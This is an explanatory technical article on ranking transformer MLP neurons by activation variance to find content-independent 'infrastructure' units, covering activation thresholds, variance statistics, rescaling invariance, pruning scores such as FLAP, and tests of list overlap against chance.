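# Activation-variance analysis and neurons that fire regardless of content

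## What it means for a neuron to fire regardless of content

Activation-variance analysis ranks the internal units of a language model by how much their outputs vary across many different texts. Many units respond to something in particular, such as a word, a topic or a programming language. Others barely change, whatever the text is about. These steady units may do work that every text requires, so "infrastructure" is a natural name for them. Whether they are a distinct kind of unit or just the low end of a ranking depends on what the units are and what it means for one to be active.

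### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers) for each. That vector starts the *residual stream* at its token's position. A stack of layers follows, often a few dozen, and each layer holds an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which many papers call the feed-forward network. Each block computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define the stream as the running sum of all outputs so far. In symbols, for layer $i$,

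$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + A^{(i)} + M^{(i)}$$

where $A$ is the attention output, $M$ is the MLP output and $r^{(0)}$ is the vector the model looked up at the start. Nothing overwrites the stream, so a later block can remove what an earlier one added only by adding its opposite. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the probabilities of the next token.

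Attention moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the output is a weighted sum of vectors that the attention block computes from those positions. The MLP block works on one position at a time, so if an MLP neuron responds to something earlier in the text, attention must have moved that information to the current position.

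In most designs, a normalization layer rescales the stream before each block. A common version, RMSNorm, divides each coordinate $x_i$ by the root mean square of all the coordinates, giving $x_i/\sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$, and then multiplies the result by a learned weight for that coordinate. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The block therefore responds to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length, and one very large coordinate shrinks all the others.

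### One neuron

The plain form of the MLP block has two matrices with a nonlinear function $\phi$ between them. For a normalized input $x$,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The vector in the middle, $\phi(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}})$, is usually several times longer than $x$. Each of its entries is a neuron. Written out for neuron $k$, the same formula becomes

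$$a_k = \phi(w_{\text{in},k}\cdot x + b_k), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_k a_k\,w_{\text{out},k}$$

The input weights $w_{\text{in},k}$ measure how far $x$ points in a certain direction. The activation function $\phi$ turns that measurement, plus a bias $b_k$, into the neuron's activation, a single number $a_k$. The block then multiplies the output weight vector $w_{\text{out},k}$ by $a_k$ and adds the result to the stream. The weights are fixed after training, so the text can affect only $a_k$, which is why researchers record activations.

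Most recent models, Llama and Qwen among them, use a gated MLP block instead, commonly in a version called SwiGLU. Each neuron then has a second set of input weights, $w_{\text{gate},k}$. Leaving out biases, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, do, the activation is a product of two terms:

$$a_k = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate},k}\cdot x)\;(w_{\text{in},k}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

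SiLU, also known as Swish, is close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. It dips below zero to about −0.28 near $z = -1.3$. When the gate term is large, the other term determines the sign of the activation, so a gated neuron can be strongly positive on one token and strongly negative on the next. The block adds the neuron's output vector to the stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative.

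One reason to study single entries of this hidden vector rather than single coordinates of the residual stream is that the stream's axes can be rotated, with every matrix adjusted to match, without changing the model's outputs (after the normalization layers' learned weights are folded into the matrices). Rotating the hidden vector's axes would generally change the outputs, because $\phi$ acts on each entry separately. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, argue on these grounds that MLP neurons are more likely than stream coordinates to represent meaningful features.

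By default, "neuron" means a hidden unit of an MLP block, but some papers use the word more broadly. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) count the rows or columns of every projection matrix as neurons, including the matrices inside attention. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) does the same. By this count, Llama-3.1-8B has 1,245,184 neurons, while its MLP blocks have 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 hidden units. Percentages of neurons from different papers therefore shouldn't be compared without checking the denominators.

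Researchers test what a neuron does with *ablation*. They replace its activation during a run with another value and measure how the model's output changes. The replacement can be zero, the neuron's mean activation over some dataset, or its activation on a different input.

### When a neuron counts as active

Firing is easy to define for some models, such as the OPT models that Voita and colleagues studied. These models use the activation function ReLU, which returns its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so a neuron fires when its activation is nonzero. In some layers of the largest model they analyzed, with 66 billion parameters, Voita and colleagues found that more than 70% of the neurons never fired on over 20 million tokens of varied text. They call such neurons dead. A dead neuron's activation is zero throughout the text and so has no variance, which means that low variance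 alone doesn't show that a neuron fires.

Smooth functions such as SiLU almost never return exactly zero, so on the ReLU test nearly every neuron would fire on nearly every token, and researchers have to choose another threshold. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) counts a neuron as activated when its value is positive. This rule is awkward for gated neurons. As Gerstner and Schütze point out, reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ does not change a neuron's behavior, because the two minus signs cancel. Under the positive-value rule, a neuron whose activation is −4 on every token never fires, but reversing the signs of both sets of weights would make it fire on every token without changing what the model computes.

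Taking the absolute value removes that problem, so it is natural to say that a gated neuron fires when its absolute activation exceeds a threshold. The threshold can be a fixed number or a rank. Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026), in *SelectInfer*, take the top 40% of neurons in each layer by absolute activation. With this rank threshold, 40% of the neurons count as active on every input, and a neuron can stop counting as active because others' absolute activations grew while its own stayed the same. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) instead calls a neuron activated if removing it changes the result, which makes "active" and "needed" the same thing by definition.

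A neuron is *content-independent* when someone could predict its activation well without knowing what the text says. Frequent firing alone does not establish this. A neuron with a constant activation meets the condition trivially. A neuron whose activation varies widely can also meet it, if the variation depends on something other than content. For example, Voita and colleagues also found neurons that switch on and off largely according to a token's position in the text.

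### Mean, variance and coefficient of variation

Suppose a researcher records one neuron's activation on $n$ tokens, $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The mean $\mu$ is the average level. The variance $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance from that level, and its square root $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. The coefficient of variation, or CV, is the standard deviation as a multiple of the mean's size:

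$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(a_t-\mu)^2, \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{|\mu|}$$

Four tokens are enough to see how the numbers behave.

| Neuron | Activations | Mean | Variance | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Bursting | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2.0 | 12 | 1.73 |
| Dead | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

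The steady neuron and the bursting neuron have the same mean, so a high average is weak evidence that a neuron is always on. The dead neuron has the lowest variance of the three, so a search for low variance alone will rank it first. Multiplying every activation by ten would multiply the variances by a hundred but leave the CVs unchanged, so variance and CV can rank the same neurons in different orders.

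### Active everywhere, found everywhere, needed everywhere

Papers on this subject use the word "universal" for different properties. Kabakibo and colleagues describe neurons that "activate universally across tasks", referring to activity. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* calls a neuron universal if models trained from different random starting weights contain a counterpart that fires on the same inputs, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) keeps that meaning. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) write of the "universal nature" of neurons whose removal severely impairs a model, and they found such neurons in all 21 models they tested. The word can therefore mean that a neuron is active on all inputs, that it recurs in independently trained models, or that everything the model does depends on it. None of these properties implies another.

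A neuron can fire regardless of content without being important to the model or recurring in other training runs. For example, a neuron might have an activation of about 3 on every token of every text, but output weights so close to zero that it adds almost nothing to the residual stream and ablating it has no measurable effect. If the developers trained the model again from different starting weights, the new model might have no neuron that behaves this way.

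A neuron can recur in every model without being active on all inputs or generally needed. For example, five models trained from different starting points might all have a neuron that fires on closing brackets in computer code. That neuron would not fire on a recipe or a love letter, and ablating it would make the model slightly worse at closing brackets and at nothing else.

In the remaining case, the model needs a neuron for every prediction, even though the neuron is inactive on nearly all tokens and has no counterpart in another training run. Suppose a neuron's activation is 500 on the first token of each text and zero on every later token. Attention in later layers draws on the first position at every step, and without this neuron's contribution all the model's predictions fail. In a text of a thousand tokens its mean activation is 0.5, which may well leave it far down a list of the most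 active neurons. Suppose also that a second training run spreads the same job over forty neurons, none of which resembles this one. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2025) describes similar neurons, which respond to the start-of-text token and whose removal harms unrelated tasks.

If a neuron's activation is zero on every token of a text, replacing it with zero changes nothing, so the neuron is not necessary for that text under zero ablation. A neuron that is necessary for every text must therefore be nonzero on at least one token of each text, but it need not be nonzero on every token.

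The properties can still occur together in real models. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that ablating recurring neurons significantly increases the model's prediction error, and Ji and colleagues look for units that are strongly active on varied prompts and whose removal causes a collapse. But the definitions don't guarantee that the properties occur together, so each case has to be tested by experiment.

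### The names in use

"Infrastructure" has no agreed technical definition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses the phrase "shared infrastructure" loosely, and for whole MLP blocks rather than neurons. An "infrastructure unit" is most usefully defined as a unit that is content-independent and supports the model's processing in general. Recorded activations can provide evidence of content-independence, but testing whether a unit supports general processing requires an intervention such as ablation.

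Researchers use many similar labels. In addition to those above, *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "common neurons", and *Towards Interpretable Hallucination Analysis and Mitigation in LVLMs via Contrastive Neuron Steering* (Lyu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "always-on neurons". The always-on neurons belong to a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a model's activations as a small number of active units chosen from a large set. This autoencoder is placed in the part of a vision-language model that processes images.

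| Label | Used by | Kind of unit | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | Ji and colleagues | Row or column of any projection matrix | Strong activity on varied prompts, and collapse on removal |
| Critical | Qin and colleagues | Unit in any component of a layer | Damage on removal |
| Common | Li and colleagues | MLP neuron | Membership of the sets found for four different tasks |
| General-purpose, or model-specific | Kabakibo and colleagues | MLP neuron | Strong activity across tasks |
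| General | Yu and Ananiadou | MLP neuron | Response to the start token, and damage to unrelated tasks on removal |
| Always-on | Lyu and colleagues | Sparse-autoencoder unit | Place among the 20 most active units for every image |

"Critical" neurons are those the model needs, and "always-on" neurons are those that are constantly active. Neither property implies the other. When Lyu and colleagues set their always-on units to zero, the model's accuracy hardly changed.

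## Ranking neurons by how much their activation varies

The candidates for content-independent neurons are those with the lowest activation variance. People who compress networks use the same kind of ranking to choose which neurons to keep. In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) shrank image classifiers by keeping the neurons with the highest variance, which they assumed carry more information. If that assumption holds, the lowest-variance neurons are the ones a model can most easily spare.

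### From prompts to a list

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Run the model on each prompt and read every neuron's activation at every token.
3. Keep a running mean and variance for each neuron.
4. Sort the neurons by variance, or by a related statistic.
5. Set a cut-off and keep the neurons below it.

Running totals are necessary because the raw recordings are enormous. Storing the activations of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 MLP neurons on a million tokens, at two bytes each, would take more than 900 gigabytes. An update rule that B. P. Welford published in 1962 needs only a count and two numbers per neuron. When the $n$-th activation $a_n$ arrives, the rule updates the mean $\mu$ and the sum of squared deviations $M$:

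$$\mu_n = \mu_{n-1} + \frac{a_n-\mu_{n-1}}{n}, \qquad M_n = M_{n-1} + (a_n-\mu_{n-1})(a_n-\mu_n)$$

After $n$ tokens, the variance is $M_n/n$. Many programs divide by $n-1$ instead, which makes no practical difference over thousands of tokens. For a neuron that outputs 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0, the running mean goes 2.0, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 and $M$ goes 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.08, so the variance is $0.08/4 = 0.02$.

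The textbook shortcut for variance, the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, works worst for the neurons this search is meant to find. If a neuron has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.001, the two quantities are 100.000001 and 100. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it can't represent the difference between them, and the computed variance is just rounding error.

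Step 2 does not specify where in the neuron to measure variance. Berisha, Mehnert and Condurache (2025), in *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks*, applied the procedure to image-recognition models and compared measuring before the activation function with measuring after it. They removed the lower-ranked half of the neurons from the MLP blocks of DeiT-Base, a transformer that classifies images with 81.73% accuracy. Before retraining, accuracy was 66.40% when they measured after the function and 0.43% when they measured before it. The function in this model, GELU, maps negative inputs to a narrow range just below zero, so a neuron whose input varies between −3 and −10 has high variance before the function and almost none after it. For a gated neuron, the natural place to measure is the product of its two terms, because that product multiplies the output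 weights.

Researchers must also choose which neurons to rank together and where to set the cut-off. Berisha and colleagues rank the neurons of all layers in one list, which lets layers with small activations fill the low end. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, a method for finding neurons that contribute steadily within one domain such as code, rank neurons within each layer instead, because their scores tend to rise with depth. There is no obvious cut-off. Most neurons in DeiT-Base have low variance, and the lowest-ranked neurons, nearly 60% of the total, together account for only 10% of the variance.

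### Variation within prompts and between them

A researcher can pool all tokens from all prompts and compute one variance, or first average each prompt and then compute the variance of the averages. These procedures measure different things. Suppose there are $P$ prompts of $L$ tokens each. Write $a_{p,t}$ for the activation at token $t$ of prompt $p$, $m_p$ for the average over prompt $p$, and $\mu$ for the average over everything. Then

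$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p,t}(a_{p,t}-\mu)^2}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p,t}(a_{p,t}-m_p)^2}_{\text{within-prompt}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}(m_p-\mu)^2}_{\text{between-prompt}}$$

This follows from writing $a_{p,t}-\mu$ as $(a_{p,t}-m_p)+(m_p-\mu)$ and squaring it. The cross terms sum to zero within each prompt because the deviations from that prompt's average do. If the prompts differ in length, the same identity holds when each prompt is weighted by its number of tokens.

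Pooling all tokens gives the total variance, while averaging within each prompt first gives only the between-prompt part. Consider a neuron, perhaps a comma detector, that outputs 10 on one token in ten of every prompt and 0 on the rest. Its average on every prompt is 1, so the between-prompt variance is 0. The within-prompt variance is $0.1\times(10-1)^2+0.9\times(0-1)^2=9$. A researcher who averages first will put this neuron at the top of the list of constant neurons, though its activation depends entirely on which token it is processing.

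The total alone can mislead too. These three neurons all have a total variance of 9:

| Neuron | Activation | Within-prompt | Between-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token detector | 10 on one token in ten of every prompt, otherwise 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Language detector | 6 throughout every French prompt (half the set), 0 throughout every English one | 0 | 9 |
| Position neuron | 6 on the first half of every prompt, 0 on the second half | 9 | 0 |

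Only the position neuron is content-independent, since a token's place in the prompt is enough to predict the neuron's activation. It resembles the positional neurons that Voita and colleagues found. Yet its two variances are exactly the same as the token detector's. Averaging each neuron's activation at each position over all prompts, then computing the variance of those averages across positions, can separate the two. This variance is the full 9 for the position neuron but close to zero for the token detector, provided that the detector's tokens fall in different places in different prompts.

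Averaging activations over tokens before measuring their variation is common practice. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) average each gated neuron's absolute activation over the input tokens of a prompt, then compute the standard deviation across prompts, using 800 prompts from each dataset. Differences between prompts are relevant to their aim, which is to find neurons that respond more to one task than another. A low standard deviation on this measure is necessary for content-independence but far from sufficient.

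Prompt length also affects between-prompt variance. Suppose the token detector fires at random on a tenth of tokens, rather than on exactly one in ten. The prompt averages then scatter around 1. If tokens vary independently, the variance of these averages is the within-prompt variance divided by the prompt length $L$, or $9/L$. That is 0.45 for 20-token prompts and 0.01 for 900-token prompts, so the same neuron looks 45 times as steady on the longer prompts. Real tokens are correlated with their neighbors, so the variance falls more slowly with length, but between-prompt variances from prompts of different lengths still can't be compared without a correction.

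### Which tokens and which prompts

The first token of a text should be analyzed separately because many models have *massive activations*, residual stream values that are far larger than the rest and appear at only a few token positions, often including the first. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's vector in Qwen3-4B becomes very large at the same layer for every input tried. These inputs ranged from commonsense questions to mathematics, and from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000.

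A neuron that fires strongly only on the first token can move from one end of a variance ranking to the other depending on whether the researcher includes that token. Suppose a neuron outputs 500 on the first token and 1 on every other token. Over prompts of 100 tokens, its mean is 5.99 and its variance is about 2,465. Over prompts of 1,000 tokens, its mean is 1.50 and its variance is about 249. Without the first token, its mean is 1 and its variance is 0 at any length. If half the prompts have 100 tokens and half have 1,000, the variance between prompt means is about 5, entirely because the prompts differ in length.

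If every prompt opens with the same instructions, including them in each prompt's average activation makes neurons appear more constant across prompts. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if all prompts begin with the same 30 tokens, every neuron has the same activations on those tokens in every prompt. If 20 tokens of varied text follow, the shared opening makes up 60% of each prompt's average, and the between-prompt variance falls to $0.4^2$, or 16%, of what the varied text alone would give.

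It also matters whether activations are recorded on the prompt or on the model's reply. Siam and colleagues record on the prompt, whereas Ji and colleagues record on the tokens the model generates. Wang and colleagues scored neurons in Qwen3-4B on Python programming tasks, either at every generated token or only at the first, and then set the top 1% of each layer's MLP neurons to zero. Accuracy on those tasks fell from 82.28% to 3.17% when they chose the neurons using all tokens, and to 70.37% when they used only first tokens. They attribute the gap to the number of observations, which is plausible, since 378 prompts yield 378 first tokens but 98,560 tokens in all. But the first token of a reply is also unusual, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

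Taking absolute values can make a neuron look constant when it isn't. A gated neuron that alternates between +3 and −3 has a variance of 9, but its absolute activation is always 3, even though its contribution to the residual stream reverses from one token to the next. Kabakibo and colleagues sum absolute activations over tokens, which is reasonable for finding strongly active neurons but a poor basis for claiming that a neuron does the same thing everywhere.

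Some normalizations remove the differences in variance that the ranking depends on. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each neuron's activations to z-scores by subtracting the neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This helps them group neurons that respond to the same topics. But afterward, a neuron whose activation is always near 10 and one whose activation is always near 0.1 both have mean 0 and variance 1.

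A neuron may look constant only because the prompts don't vary in the feature it responds to. If every prompt is in English, for example, a neuron that responds to English looks constant. Most studies define diversity by task. Kabakibo and colleagues use question answering, summarization and translation, and report that their list of general-purpose neurons hardly depends on the particular datasets, as long as these come from different task groups. This result concerns only variation in task. A prompt set for testing content-independence should also vary language, format, register and subject, preferably one at a time, so that if a neuron's activation changes, researchers can tell what it responds to.

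### Which statistic to rank by

A ranking by low variance alone favors faint neurons as well as dead ones:

| Neuron | Mean | Standard deviation | Variance | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| C (dead) | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Raw variance puts A last, though A is the only neuron that is strongly and steadily on. The CV puts A ahead of B but is undefined for C, a dead neuron, because it requires dividing by zero. Programmers often avoid this by adding a tiny number $\epsilon$ to the denominator. C's CV then becomes $0/\epsilon = 0$, which returns it to the top of the list. With the inverse ratio, $|\mu|/(\sigma+\epsilon)$, higher values mean steadier activation, so C's score of 0 puts it at the bottom.

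Dividing by the mean does not solve the problem of faint neurons. A neuron with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.00001 has a CV of 0.01 and would rank ahead of A. Any search for neurons that are always on therefore also needs to require a minimum level of activity.

Among the scores that Wang and colleagues compare is the mean of a neuron's contribution divided by its standard deviation, which is the inverse of the coefficient of variation (CV). They zeroed the top five MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B and tested the model on HumanEval+, a set of Python problems on which it normally scores 83.54%. The score fell to 0 when they chose the neurons by the mean alone, but was 86.59% when they chose them by the ratio. They explain that such ratios can give high ranks to weak, nonzero fluctuations. But in the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, zeroing the top 1% of each layer by the ratio cut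 accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 84.70% to 52.81%, while zeroing the top 1% by the mean cut it only to 80.81%. They had chosen both sets on mathematics problems and left out neurons that also ranked high on ordinary text.

Their own score is meant to reward a large positive mean and a small variance together. It is a cautious estimate of the mean, roughly the mean minus 1.64 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With the 98,560 tokens of the programming tasks, the amount subtracted is about half a percent of one standard deviation, so the ranking is almost a ranking by the mean. Because the standard error measures uncertainty about the mean, it shrinks with more data even when the neuron's activation varies as much as before. A ranking meant to reward steadiness has to use the variance directly.

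Firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a neuron is active, avoids the problem of silent neurons. It also takes little compute to measure, and Voita and colleagues relied only on whether each neuron was active. But it ignores the size of the activation. A neuron can fire on every token while its activation ranges from 1 to 100 depending on the topic. A neuron that fires often can also still prefer particular content. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes seven neurons that fire on between 79% and 91% of 512,000 tokens, but where they switch off depends on the text. One of them, active on 88.4% of tokens, fires on words such as "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause and goes silent at clause boundaries. Another, active on 79.2%, fires on dollar signs, dates and names.

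Another option is the entropy of a neuron's activity across domains. Let $r_d$ be the neuron's firing frequency in domain $d$, and let $p_d$ be $r_d$ divided by the sum of the frequencies over all domains. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{d} p_d \log_2 p_d$$

With four domains, a neuron that fires equally often in each has the maximum entropy of 2 bits, and a neuron that fires in only one has an entropy of 0. Low entropy works well for finding specialists, but high entropy is much less informative, because a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand in every domain scores the same 2 bits as a neuron that fires on every token. Differences within a domain don't affect the score either, so a neuron that fires only on commas also scores 2 bits if commas are equally common in every domain.

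The remaining method, used by Ji and colleagues among others, lists the most active neurons for each prompt and keeps those that appear on every list, without measuring spread. This rules out silent neurons. But a neuron can stay on every list while its average activation varies between 5 and 50, if 5 is enough to rank near the top. The neuron that fires on one token in ten also qualifies if an average of 1 is high for its layer.

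### Rescaling a neuron without changing the model

Raw variance has a further weakness. Take a neuron in a ReLU network and multiply its input weights and bias by a positive number $c$. Because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, its activation becomes $c$ times as large on every token. Now divide its output weights by $c$. The two changes cancel in the neuron's contribution to the residual stream:

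$$(c\,a_k)\left(\frac{w_{\text{out},k}}{c}\right) = a_k\,w_{\text{out},k}$$

The model gives exactly the same outputs as before. In a gated block the change is even simpler. Multiplying only $w_{\text{in},k}$ by $c$ scales the activation and leaves the gate alone. (In a plain MLP with a smooth function such as GELU, scaling the input does not simply scale the output, so the argument is not exact there.)

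The neuron's variance, however, is now $c^2\sigma^2$. If $c=0.01$, neuron A from the table has a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.01 and a variance of 0.0001. Its variance now ranks it as more constant than B, although the model's behavior and A's CV of 0.1 haven't changed.

Weight decay, a common training technique that pulls weights toward zero, tends to balance the sizes of a neuron's input and output weights, so raw variances in a trained model may carry some information about importance. But two neurons with equal variance don't necessarily have equal effects.

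Multiplying the variance by the squared length of the output weights removes the dependence on $c$, since

$$(c^2\sigma_k^2)\,\left\|\frac{w_{\text{out},k}}{c}\right\|^2 = \sigma_k^2\,\|w_{\text{out},k}\|^2$$

An, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, introduced a score of this form in a pruning method called FLAP, but for a different reason. They wanted to know how much damage it does to replace an activation with its average. The replacement changes the block's output by $(a_k-\mu_k)\,w_{\text{out},k}$, and the average squared length of that change is exactly $\sigma_k^2\|w_{\text{out},k}\|^2$, so a low score means the average is a good substitute. The mean covers every token in every calibration text, so variation within a text counts.

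An and colleagues compared this score with plain variance by removing half of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, and measuring perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). The weighted score did better in three of the four ways they tried of dividing the cuts between layers and between attention and MLP blocks. In their preferred arrangement, it gave a perplexity of 31.80, against 33.33 for plain variance and 12.62 for the intact model. When they cut every layer and block equally, plain variance did slightly better, at 55.41 against 57.57. The correction seems to matter in practice, but only modestly in this model.

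Scores also differed greatly between layers, so An and colleagues standardized them by subtracting each layer's average score and dividing by the standard deviation of that layer's scores. A neuron's standardized score shows how it compares with others in its own layer.

FLAP's score still can't identify units that are always on, because dead neurons get the lowest possible score, zero. Excluding them requires a separate minimum level of activity. A fixed threshold on the mean activation would bring back the dependence on $c$. A better choice is a threshold on $|\mu_k|\,\|w_{\text{out},k}\|$, the length of the neuron's average contribution to the stream, which rescaling leaves unchanged. Rescaling also leaves Wang and colleagues' measure of contribution unchanged. They project $a_k w_{\text{out},k}$ onto the direction of the whole block's output at that token, so that the contributions of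 all the neurons add up to the length of that output.

| Statistic | Silent or faint neurons | Effect of rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Raw variance | Rank as most constant | Changes by $c^2$ |
| CV | Undefined if dead, may rank high if faint | None |
| Firing frequency | Dead neurons rank last | None if the threshold is zero |
| Entropy across domains | Undefined if dead, may rank high if rarely active | None if the threshold is zero |
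| Presence on every top-activity list | Drop out | A large $c$ can put almost any live neuron on every list |
| FLAP's score | Rank as most constant | None |

### Testing the list on new prompts

A list of the lowest values among hundreds of thousands of noisy variance estimates will include some neurons by luck. For between-prompt variance, the sample size is the number of prompts $P$, however many tokens each contains. If prompt averages follow a bell curve, the typical relative error of the estimated variance is $\sqrt{2/(P-1)}$, which is 82% with four prompts and 5% with 800. With four prompts, about 20 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B would have an estimated between-prompt variance below a thousandth of the true value by chance.

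The remedy is to split the prompts into non-overlapping sets, make a list from each, and measure how far the lists agree. Variances, means and CVs for the chosen neurons should likewise come from prompts not used to choose them. The lists also have to agree more than randomly chosen lists would. If two lists each hold a random fraction $f$ of the neurons, then on average a fraction $f$ of either list also appears on the other. Many papers instead report intersection over union (IoU, or Jaccard similarity), the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two random lists, the IoU is about $f/(2-f)$. For three random lists, on average a fraction $f^2$ of each list appears on both others, and the IoU is about $f^3/(1-(1-f)^3)$.

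| Fraction selected | Two lists: share in common | Two lists: IoU | Three lists: share in common | Three lists: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 16% | 8.2% |

The 40% cut-off that Kabakibo and colleagues use makes the chance level high. In Llama-3.2-3B, they found that any two tasks had 68% to 72% of the neurons in common, and all three had about 60%. If these figures are shares of a list, chance would give 40% and 16%, so the agreement is real but weaker than it sounds. For lists they describe in the same way, they also report an overlap of only 24% to 26% between tasks, which they take as proof that each task activates its own neurons. They do not define this overlap. If it is an IoU, it equals the chance level for that measure and contradicts the first result, since a 70% share corresponds to an IoU of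 about 54%.

Such comparisons have a lower bound, the overlap expected by chance, and an upper bound, the overlap between lists from the same kind of text. Kabakibo and colleagues split each dataset into ten groups of ten prompts and found an average overlap of 58.6% to 69.5% within a task, no higher than their first figure for different tasks. The comparison is not quite fair, because the lists for different tasks were less noisy, having come from 100 prompts each. With equal numbers of prompts, the drop from within-task to between-task overlap would show how much the lists depend on the task.

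With smaller selections, even a low overlap can be far above chance. Wang and colleagues selected the top 1% of MLP neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B separately for mathematics, code and general text. The three-way IoU was 0.085, about 2,500 times the chance level. When they selected the top 10%, it rose to 0.137, but that is only about 37 times chance. Most of the selected neurons were specific to one or two of the domains.

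The overlap expected by chance depends on which layers the selected neurons come from. Suppose two lists each contain 1,000 of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons. Random selection gives an overlap of about 0.2% if the neurons come from the whole model, and 7% if they all come from one layer of 14,336 neurons. Even an overlap far above chance does not establish that the neurons fire regardless of content, because a neuron with unusually large activations will appear on every list of the most active neurons, and the rescaling argument shows that large activations need not mean a large effect.

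Ji and colleagues ran the test with five groups of prompts that had no questions in common. The average IoU between the resulting lists ranged from about 74% to 97% across the models. Since each list held less than 0.25% of a model's units, chance cannot explain this overlap. But the five groups are very similar. Each has one multiple-choice question, one mathematics problem, one request for a short program, and one arithmetic word problem in Chinese, and the multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems carry the same instructions every time. The lists therefore stay largely the same when the questions change. Testing whether they also do so when the language or format changes would require groups that differ in those respects, for example with Chinese arithmetic in one group and French news or Arabic poetry in another.

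## Whether a constant unit is more than a bias term

Suppose a search turns up an MLP neuron that outputs exactly 10 on every token of every text. A short argument suggests that the model doesn't need it:

1. Because the activation never changes, it carries no information about the text.
2. The neuron adds the same vector, $10\,w_{\text{out}}$, to the residual stream at every position.
3. The MLP block's bias, $b_{\text{out}}$, is also a fixed vector that the block adds at every position.
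4. So an engineer could add $10\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the bias, delete the neuron, and have a model with exactly the same outputs.

Llama models leave this bias out, but adding one takes only one number per coordinate of the residual stream.

The argument is sound for a neuron this constant. It shows that the model can do without the neuron, but the model may still need the vector that the neuron supplies. A bias also carries no information about the text, yet later neurons may work properly only when it is there. If the argument applies to the neurons that variance rankings find, they are bias terms that training happened to store in neurons. But those neurons are only nearly constant, so whether it applies depends largely on how much a neuron can vary before the argument fails.

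### The cost of replacing a neuron with its mean

When someone replaces a neuron's activation $a$ with a constant $c$, the average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-c)^2] = \sigma^2 + (\mu-c)^2$$

This follows from writing $a-c$ as $(a-\mu)+(\mu-c)$ and squaring, since the cross term averages to zero. The error is smallest when $c$ is the mean $\mu$, and it then equals the variance $\sigma^2$.

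Berisha and colleagues based Variance-Based Pruning on this identity. They remove the neurons with the lowest variance and move those neurons' average contributions into the bias. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of removed neurons, the new bias is

$$b'_{\text{out}} = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_{k\in\mathcal{P}} \mu_k\,w_{\text{out},k}$$

Removing 20% of the MLP neurons in DeiT-Base this way, about 7,400 of 36,864, lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.73% to 80.87% without retraining. Removing 55% lowered it to 57.58%, and ten epochs of fine-tuning (ten passes through the training images) brought it back to 80.67%.

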